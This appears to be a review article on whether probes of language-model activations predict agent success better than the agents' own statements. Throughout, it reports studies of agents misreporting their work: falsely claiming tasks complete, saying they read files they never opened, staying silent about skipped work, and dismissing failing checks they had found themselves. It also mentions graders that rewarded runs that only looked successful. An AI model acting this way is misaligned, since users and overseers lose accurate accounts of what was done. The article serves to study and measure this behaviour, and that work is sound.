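# Internal signals of task success in language-model agents, compared with what the agents say

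## Agents, hidden activations and how a confidence signal is scored

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps. It writes a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. People use agents to fix software, query databases and operate computers. When an agent finishes, it usually states whether it succeeded, and this statement is often wrong. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that have to keep building on their own code, agents reported the work as complete and named no failing check in 52% of the steps they failed.

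While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers. A small classifier that takes those numbers as input can often predict whether the run succeeded, and in many studies it does so better than the model's own statement. Together, the two findings might suggest that the model knows it failed and does not say so. Whether that is true depends a good deal on details of method, so this section describes the method first.

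### An agent run and the check on it

In one coding task from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents had to add an identifier to the search results of Open Library, an online book catalogue. An agent on such a task receives a description of the problem and a copy of the code. It reads files, edits them and runs commands, and each command and its output become part of the text that the model reads at the next step. The run ends when the agent submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. Here the patch was one plausible line that added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches.

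A trajectory is the full record of a run. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) represents it as a sequence of pairs (g, o), one per step, where g is the text the model generates and o is what the environment returns. Each trajectory has a label y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the paper's set-up, the model must answer every turn with a thought and an action, and it ends the run with a "submit" action, which the instructions tell it to use only when it believes the task is complete. An agent that submits has therefore implicitly claimed that the task is complete, even if it writes no closing report.

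The label comes from a check outside the model. According to *When Agents Fail* (2026), a run on SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real software problems, succeeds only if the patch makes the designated failing tests pass and breaks no test that passed before. On Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work at a command line, a program inspects the state of the machine at the end. The agent usually cannot see the tests that decide the label, and passing the visible tests can be weak evidence of success. In one run in *Multi-step SWE*, the model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout engine that passed every public test but sized floating boxes incorrectly. Two public tests covered such boxes, compared with 22 hidden tests.

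The Open Library patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues had shown it to two reviewing agents built on the same model as the agent that wrote it. The one told to judge whether the patch was correct put the chance of success at 85%. The other, told to look for bugs, noticed that the code that assembles the output would still drop the new field, and gave 25%. A model's stated confidence therefore depends on how it is asked, and this matters whenever a study compares "the model's own confidence" with something else.

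Checks can also be wrong. Mammen and colleagues found 19 database tasks in their benchmark with malformed or inconsistent reference answers. A classifier trained to predict the resulting labels will learn their errors too.

### Hidden activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Slightly simplified from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, the vector at layer ℓ is

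h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP term (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate vectors are the hidden activations. Because of attention, the vector at the last token of a trajectory can carry information about an error message from many steps earlier.

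The model in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) has 40 layers and produces a vector of 2,048 numbers for each token at each layer, so a trajectory of 20,000 tokens would yield 800,000 vectors. Researchers have to choose which ones to use. In that study, they cut each run after turn 1, 3, 5 or 10 and took the vectors for the last token the model had written, at four depths in the network. Mammen and colleagues instead took the final-layer vector at the end of each action except the closing submit, and averaged these over the run.

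The text and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) determine the activations, so a researcher who has the weights can save a trajectory, feed it through the same model later and recover the vectors. Kaddour and colleagues studied GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, whose makers do not publish the weights, so they could collect stated confidence but no activations. Mammen and colleagues had the weights of their three coding models, which are small, with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights each. Most of the evidence on activations comes from small open models, while most of the evidence on false success claims comes from large closed ones. Combining the two assumes that what holds for one kind of model holds for the other.

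### Probes and directions

Suppose a researcher has 500 trajectories, each with one activation vector h and a label. A linear probe multiplies every number in h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for the labelled successes and low for the labelled failures. It usually does this by minimising the log loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which grows without limit as the probability given to the correct outcome approaches 0. Training the probe does not change the language model.

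With 2,048 weights and 500 examples, a linear probe can nearly always find weights that sort the examples perfectly, even when the labels are random. Its accuracy on its training data is therefore almost no evidence of a real signal. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network instead of a linear probe on about 6,000 true and false sentences with shuffled labels. It still classified 62.5% of its training sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

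The remedy is to test the probe on examples it never saw in training. But if an agent attempts each task several times, and attempts at the same task appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by recognising the task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* keeps all attempts at a task in the same set, tunes the probe's settings only on the training data, and runs the same procedure on random noise and shuffled labels to confirm that it finds nothing there. Mammen and colleagues also compress each vector to 64 numbers before fitting, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the training examples.

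A simpler method needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activation of the failed runs from the average activation of the successful runs. The result d is a direction in activation space, and the projection of a new activation h onto it, d · h, gives a score. With only two numbers per vector, suppose the successes average (3, 1) and the failures average (1, 1). Then d is (2, 0). A new run at (2.5, 4) scores 5, and the point halfway between the averages scores 4, so the new run is on the successful side. The weight vector w of a linear probe is also a direction. Steering adds a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model generates text. If the output changes in the expected way, that is evidence that the direction influences what the model writes.

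Steering matters because a good probe score alone cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues stress that activations can contain information that no later computation uses. "Internal signal" is a neutral term for whatever can be read about success from the activations with a probe or direction, and it leaves open whether the model "knows" anything.

### Three sources of confidence

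A figure for how likely a run is to have succeeded can come from three places.

One confidence signal is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. It takes no extra computation, but it depends as much on how expected the wording was as on whether the content is right. One of the models that Azaria and Mitchell tested gave the sentence "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", mostly because the false sentence is shorter. Token probabilities work better when there are only a few short possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test.

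Another source of a confidence signal is what the model says, which may be a percentage, a hedge such as "this should work", or a plain claim that the task is done. Anyone can collect these statements from any model, but training shapes them as it does the rest of the model's text.

The third source is the activations, from which the model computes both its token probabilities and its statements. A probe can weigh the activations differently from the way the model does. The statements also don't simply repeat the token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that activations around the end of an answer explain a good part of the model's stated confidence that token probabilities do not.

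### Scoring a confidence signal

Researchers mostly use three scores, and a signal can do well on one and badly on another.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*). A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one.

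Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches the observed success rate. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The best possible score is zero.

The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is the outcome. Lower scores are better, and poor ordering and poor calibration both raise the score.

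Now take ten runs, of which four succeeded, and three sources of confidence.

| Confidence given | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent states 0.9 every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| A probe gives 0.7 to the successes and 0.2 to the failures | 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| An agent states 0.4 every time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |

An agent that states 0.9 confidence on each of ten runs and succeeds on four has an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence is the same for successes and failures. Its ECE is 0.5, the difference between 0.9 and its success rate of 0.4. Its Brier score is 0.49, the average of 0.01 for each of the four successes and 0.81 for each of the six failures.

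The probe ranks every successful run above every failed one, but its ECE is 0.24 because its scores are not extreme enough. The four runs it scores at 0.7 all succeed, a gap of 0.3, and the six it scores at 0.2 all fail, a gap of 0.2. If it had scored one of the failures at 0.8, it would have misordered four of the 24 pairs of a successful and a failed run, and its AUROC would have dropped from 1 to 0.83.

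An agent that states 0.4 for every run and succeeds on 40% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Something similar happened when Mammen and colleagues turned token probabilities into a confidence score for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on command-line tasks. The ECE was 0.006, which is nearly perfect, but the AUROC was 0.482, slightly worse than chance. The score was little more than the model's average success rate, repeated for every run.

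Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Anyone who has past outcomes can rescale a set of confidence figures to match the observed success rates without changing their order. The usual technique, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve to the raw scores. Kaddour and colleagues report that it reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex as a patch reviewer from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC stayed at 0.58, because rescaling adds no information about which patches work. AUROC is therefore usually the score to look at first when testing whether the activations contain information that the model's statement lacks. The two scores can lead to different verdicts. On a model trained to forecast news events, Sarfati and colleagues found that their probe and the model's stated probability ranked outcomes about equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe was better calibrated, with less than half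 the ECE (0.044 against 0.093).

Comparing ECE or Brier scores across studies requires some care. ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins, which varies between studies. The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on the agent's success rate. Always predicting the average success rate gives a score of 0.24 when 40% of runs succeed and about 0.17 when 22.5% do, though neither prediction distinguishes successful runs from failed ones.

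### Early history

Linear probes are older than language-model agents. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced them to study what each layer of a network contributes. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly, and reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia, though it trained the whole model rather than only a probe. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) looked for what models know, as distinct from what they say, without using labels. It completed each question with both "yes" and "no" and searched for a direction along which the two probabilities sum to one. This method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers.

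Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on true and false sentences from five topics and tested it on a sixth, with average accuracies of 71% and 83% for two models of about 7 billion weights. Asking the weaker model directly, with a few worked examples, was about 54% accurate. The classifier did less well on sentences that the model had written itself. Researchers disagreed early on about what such results mean. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found cases where probing did better on some inputs and asking did better on others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argued that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge and not truthfulness. Newer models have long overtaken the ones in the earliest of these studies, and none of those studies involved an agent run.

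### From a signal to "it knows and does not say"

Six claims must be true before we can conclude from a working probe that a model knows it failed and keeps quiet about it. Each can be false even if all the earlier ones are true.

1. A probe can read success from the activations. It must predict outcomes better than chance on tasks it has not seen, and for agents it must do so for whole runs as well as for single answers.
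2. The reading beats the statement. The comparison has to use the same runs and a fair way of asking, and it has to name the score on which the probe wins.
3. The signal concerns the model itself and not only the difficulty of the task. A probe that merely detects hard tasks would predict the failures of many models, and a different model reading the same text could do the job equally well. Kadavath and colleagues already saw this rival explanation for their own results.
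4. The signal counts as knowledge. A trace of failure that nothing else in the model draws on may be something a researcher can know about the model without being something the model knows.
5. The report leaves the signal out. There must be a gap between what the internal signal indicates and what the model states. When both are wrongly confident, the model has left nothing out.
6. Leaving it out is dishonest. The model might have had no working route from the signal to its words, or training might have taught it to close every task with the same cheerful summary, and it is a further question whether either of those deserves the name.

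## What agents say about their own success

A probe can be compared with a model's stated self-assessment, which is anything the model writes about whether its run, or part of it, succeeded. This can be a sentence in the closing message or a value in a field that the surrounding program provides for this purpose.

A percentage is the easiest kind of self-report to score, but agents seldom give one unless asked. To score a hedge, researchers have to judge how much doubt it expresses. A claim of completion is binary, whether the agent makes it in words, in a status field or just by submitting its work.

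The last form of self-assessment is silence about a known shortfall. An agent might deliver a review of a code repository without mentioning that it never opened forty of the files. Here "known" means only that the trajectory contains evidence of the shortfall. The silence counts as a self-assessment because a reader who asked for a full review and receives one without caveats will assume it is complete.

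### False by the outcome, false by the trajectory

An agent's claim that it completed a task can conflict with the outcome, for example when the agent says a feature works but the hidden tests fail. The claim can also conflict with the agent's own trajectory, such as when the agent says it ran the tests but the trajectory contains no such command.

Checking an agent's report against the outcome can give a different result from checking it against the trajectory. If an agent passes every test it can see, reports success and then fails a hidden test, the outcome contradicts its report, but perhaps nothing in its trajectory did. Another agent might read 60 of 100 files, happen to find every bug and report that it read all 100. Its trajectory contradicts that report, although its list of bugs is correct.

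An agent's false claim may be an ordinary mistake if only the outcome shows that it is false. When the trajectory contradicts the claim, the contrary evidence was in the text the model was processing, so these cases are a better starting point for investigating whether the model knew. However, most of the probes that researchers compare with such claims learn to predict the outcome. A probe that predicts failing tests does not necessarily detect that the agent skipped a file, so its score is not directly comparable to a rate of false claims about actions.

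### OverclaimBench

The most careful measurement by the trajectory standard comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios, each of which asks an agent to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
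- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a sprint plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 documents)

The prompts put no pressure on the agent and ask it to report how it scoped its review. The largest collection takes up 76% of the smallest context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so lack of space does not explain why an agent skips files.

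The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line programs and four open-weight models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. Each model did each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. That gave 1,140 runs.

The researchers measured coverage from the agents' tool calls. For each file, they listed the lines that appear in no other file of the scenario, and they counted the file as touched if a tool returned at least one of those lines to the agent. This rule is generous, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had read less than half of the lines.

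The agent left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted these runs by comparing the delivered work with the list of untouched files. In an explicit overclaim, the agent says it read files in full that it never touched. In an omission, it makes no such claim but does not disclose the gap. In an admission, it says the review was partial. Smyth and colleagues call both overclaims and omissions "misleading", and 80.4% of the incomplete runs were one or the other.

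| Model | Incomplete runs | Explicit overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
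| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All | 774 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Grok-4.6 usually fails by saying nothing about the gaps in its reading, so a study that counted only explicit claims would rank it as by far the most honest model here. When Claude Opus 5 had a gap, it always either admitted it or claimed to have read everything.

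The criterion compares the agent's statement that it reviewed all 240 proofs with the record of which proofs it opened. Anyone can read both, so applying the criterion does not require judging the agent's intent or the quality of its review. An agent could catch every planted bug and still have overclaimed, while an agent that found nothing but said it had looked at only half the files would not have overclaimed.

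Even so, runs that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2% of the serious defects that the researchers had planted (one to four per collection), compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers had been warned of the gap.

More reading did not make the reports more candid. In a further 1,200 runs on six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade subagents, which are additional agents that the main one starts to do parts of the job. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reviews still fell, from about 276 to about 183 in 600 runs. The share may have risen because the measurement pools what all the agents read, while the main agent sees only what its subagents send back.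 If a subagent skips files and reports that it finished, the main agent may unknowingly pass on a false claim that nothing in its own context contradicts.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these rates. The researchers used large collections with scattered evidence because simpler collections did not reliably elicit the behaviour, and they designed the scenarios mostly by trying them on Claude Opus. The rates come from long, tedious reviews and probably overstate how often agents misreport short tasks.

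### Estimates before, during and after the work

OverclaimBench studies what agents volunteer about their success, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked for numerical estimates of success on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. Each estimate came from a separate agent built on the same model, not from the run that did the work. For estimates before the work, this agent saw the task and the code. For estimates during the work, it read the trajectory up to 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. For estimates afterwards, it saw the finished patch applied to the code, without the trajectory.

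| Mean estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Agents tend to greatly overestimate their chances of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks put it below 30%.

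Agents' confidence fell midway through runs, but it fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed, so the drop mostly did not reflect the agent noticing that things were going badly. At the three-quarter mark, the estimates separated successes from failures little better than chance for GPT-5.2-Codex (AUROC 0.53) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.52). Only Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were more informative, at 0.64. The reviewer that then saw only the finished patch was as confident as if the estimates had never fallen.

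All three models ranked the tasks slightly better when they estimated their success before starting work than when they did so afterwards (0.62 against 0.58, 0.53 against 0.51, and 0.64 against 0.55). Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer on how reasonable the code looks. With 100 tasks the uncertainty is large, and none of these differences is significant.

Telling the reviewer to hunt for bugs lowered its confidence, which improves calibration when most patches fail. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that didn't, so the new prompt did not make it better at telling them apart. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on broken ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though this difference too could be chance. A probe with an AUROC of 0.6 would do better than Claude's ordinary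 review but worse than its bug-hunting review.

Agents' favouritism towards their own work does not explain their overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, but Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's.

### From 3% to over 80%

Studies that check agents' claims against the outcome report very different rates, partly because they use different denominators. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents operating robot arms in 30 simulated tasks, such as inserting a graphics card. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, declared 94.6% of its episodes complete, and 26.0% of those declarations were false. It failed about 30% of its episodes and claimed completion in 82.1% of those failures. For Codex, OpenAI's coding program, running GPT-6 Astra, 21.8% of completion claims were false,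 and 70.9% of failures ended in a claim of completion. The share of claims that are false matters to a user deciding whether to trust one, while the share of failures that end in a claim matters for judging whether agents admit failure.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the agents could have seen that they had failed. On 23 of the tasks, they gave a fresh judge only the last camera frames that the agent had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success as false, and 80.9% of Codex's. In Codex's case, the judge was the same underlying model with an empty context. So the frames usually contained evidence of the failure, and the model could usually recognise it when asked directly. Codex made 92.1% of its false claims without another observation. The judge's score does not include how often it would reject a true claim, and a judge that called most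 episodes failures would also catch most false claims.

The same model can behave quite differently on other tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), another set of simulated robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra in Codex failed 20 of 75 attempts. It admitted failure in 14 of them, claimed success in 3, and hit a limit before saying anything in the other 3. Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 13 of 38 failed attempts (34%) with one surrounding program and in 11 of 41 (27%) with another. These rates look low because many of its attempts hit a limit before it could report an outcome. Among the failures where it did report one, it claimed success almost half the time with either program.

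GPT-6 Astra admitted 70% of its 20 failures in one robot test, CodeActionBench, but claimed completion in 71% of its failures in another, RUIBench. The tasks differ and 20 failures is a small sample, but the way agents are asked to report the outcome may also matter. In CodeActionBench, an agent ends its attempt with a command that has a field for success or failure, and the instructions tell it to use that command when it is finished or stuck. In RUIBench, an agent either declares completion or gives up, and one that thinks it has finished is not prompted to reconsider.

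*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, where an agent handles customer service requests such as refunds and a program checks the final database. Keyword rules sorted the closing messages, and people who checked 200 of them agreed with the rules 91.5% of the time. In 36% of the failures, the agent ended by claiming that the job was done. GPT-5.2 did this in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning argued that the action should have worked but did not check that it had. The rate was 45% to 47% for airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. That suggests agents claim success less often when the customer can detect a false claim, or when the customer's reply corrects them in time, but telecom was the only such domain.

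Advani's highest figure comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks in which the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). This count excludes 3,120 runs with no status and all set-ups in which agents never wrote "fail". The models were of the GPT-4o generation, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

Other language models did poorly at catching these claims from the transcript. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts on tau2-bench, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, because the judges treated confident closing language as a sign of completion. A simple classifier trained on counts of words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Probes on activations should be compared with a baseline like this, since part of what they detect may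 be visible in the wording.

In long coding projects, an agent's completion report only weakly predicts success. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents gave a clean report, meaning they called the step complete without naming a gap, in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. Scoring a clean report as 1 and anything else as 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.6. The models differed widely. When Claude Opus 5.5 gave a clean report, the step failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% across all its steps. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, so its clean reports were nearly useless for predicting success.

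In another 26% of failed steps, agents named specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model exceeded 37%. Some agents dismissed evidence of problems that they had found themselves. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the argument order of an email command to match a test it had written, contrary to the specification in its workspace. In another run, Fable 5.1 judged 11 methods acceptable after its own type checker had flagged them. The outcomes showed that these agents' claims of success were false, and the warnings in their trajectories make the claims harder to attribute to ignorance.

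### What developers report

Developers test for the same behaviour and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In one test in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, a model summarises a coding session that ended with failing tests and unimplemented features. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

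Yet Fable 5 explicitly overclaimed in 74% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Both results can be right, because in Anthropic's test the failures appear in the session, where the model can repeat them. An unread file leaves no error message, so to report it the agent has to compare what it did with what the user asked for, at the end of its own long task. A model may have learned to report failures it can see and still be poor at noticing work it never did.

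Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding traffic.

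Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. Stating falsehoods on request is a different failing from falsely claiming, unprompted, that a task is done.

### What the transcripts leave open

An agent's report can differ from its trajectory for very different reasons. Suppose two agents each open 150 of 240 proofs and write that they reviewed them all. As the first agent writes this, its activations may carry a trace of the unread proofs that never affects the wording. The second agent's activations may be no different from those at the end of a complete review. Both agents would have the same transcript and the same score, so the transcript alone doesn't determine whether either claim is a lie.

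The fresh judge in RUIBench shows that the model could recognise the failure when given only a few frames and a direct question. This narrows the possible explanations but does not settle which is right, because the working agent had a long history, was trying to finish, and may never have processed the same frames as evidence about success.

Agents also fail to report their successes, which is a reason to take simple disconnection seriously, since an agent that has succeeded has no obvious motive to hide it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored 20 models on simulated household tasks, once for whether the agent achieved the goal and once for whether it also reported the result correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each achieved the goal in about 40% of episodes. Doubao also reported correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%,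 often because it carried on until its steps ran out without reporting anything. The researchers caution that their scores do not identify a unique internal cause.

Four of the models in OverclaimBench have open weights, and one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, explicitly overclaimed in 42 of its 57 incomplete reviews. A researcher with access to the scenarios could record the model's activations as it writes that it has read everything, and test whether a probe can distinguish false claims from true ones.

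## Predicting a correct answer from hidden activations

Most research on predicting success from activations uses single questions with known answers, such as trivia and mathematics problems. A program can mark the answers, so researchers can collect thousands of labelled examples. An agent run yields only one label, however long it takes.

The point at which researchers record the activations limits what a probe can detect. Before the model has written anything, its activations depend only on the question, so a probe can at best estimate how well this model does on similar questions. Midway through the reasoning, the activations also depend on what the model has written so far. Once the model has answered, they depend on the answer as well, and a probe might detect a mistake that nobody could have predicted from the question.

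### Before the model answers

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They saved each model's activation at the last token of a question, before it answered. They then calculated a direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right answers. A question scores above zero if its activation lies on the right-answer side of the midpoint between the two averages.

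They learned the direction from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it unchanged on five other sets. Three asked which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic event. Another had simple sums, and the last was GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For comparison, they asked each model to state as a percentage how likely it was to answer correctly. They also trained a classifier on the question text alone, which a separate OpenAI model converted into numbers.

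| AUROC, averaged over the six models | Direction | Stated confidence | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The direction ranked questions better than stated confidence in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and test set. For some of these models, stated confidence was a weak baseline. On four of the six sets, the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance. Two of the three exceptions came from Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, whose stated confidence did better than the direction on simple sums (0.913 against 0.835) and on GSM8K (0.598 against 0.499).

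The text classifier beat the direction on TriviaQA for five of the six models but did much worse on most of the other sets. It probably learned which trivia topics each model is weak on, which is of little help on questions about cities or birth years.

Neither the direction learned from trivia questions nor the alternatives did well on GSM8K. A direction learned from GSM8K itself worked reasonably well there, so the activations did contain some information about correctness, but that direction differed from the trivia one. Adding trivia examples left the GSM8K score near chance. On the factual sets, 160 examples were enough for a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540. The small number needed is encouraging for work on agents, where researchers may have only a few hundred labelled runs.

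Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Those questions had the lowest scores, below even the questions that the models attempted and got wrong. So the direction is related to the model's behavior, at least in extreme cases. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that it might equally be called a confidence direction. Many of the wrong answers with high scores were near misses, such as giving A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

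Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics and code problems, again using activations from before the model writes anything. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.84 across three sets of problems, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that uses only word frequencies. So a probe can predict success on mathematics from the question if it is trained on mathematics problems.

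The prediction gets worse when the model reasons for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at all three of its reasoning effort levels, scoring the majority answer out of five attempts.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe (AUROC) | Small neural network (AUROC) | Word frequencies (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
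| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the signal is still present at high effort but in a form that a linear probe can't detect, because a small neural network recovers much of the loss. That recovery is weak evidence, because the figures average three test sets, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. The model solved 28 of them at high effort, so a third of the average depends on two failures. A larger set of 2,975 contest problems provides better evidence. On that set, the rank correlation between the linear probe's prediction and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, and the neural network did worse still, at 0.11. The signal's weakening therefore looks real, but the recovery looks doubtful. Some of the weakening is unrelated to activations, since the word-frequency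 classifier declined as well.

On the same contest problems, the activations predicted how hard human students find a problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than they predicted how often the model solves it (0.40 to 0.64). Lugoloobi and colleagues did not collect the model's stated confidence, so their results show that success can be predicted from activations, but not whether this prediction is more accurate than the model's stated confidence.

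### During the reasoning and after the answer

A model that reasons at length often reaches several intermediate answers before its final one. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that a probe could predict from the model's activations whether an intermediate answer was correct. Stopping the model once the probe's score was high avoided generating a large share of the text. Without early stopping, the models often kept re-checking answers that were already right, which suggests that they make poor use of the information the probe detects.

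How much the reasoning improves a probe's predictions depends on the task. Sarfati and colleagues studied models that forecast news events. The models receive a question and some news articles, reason, and give a short answer with a probability. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76, and a probe late in the reasoning did no better.

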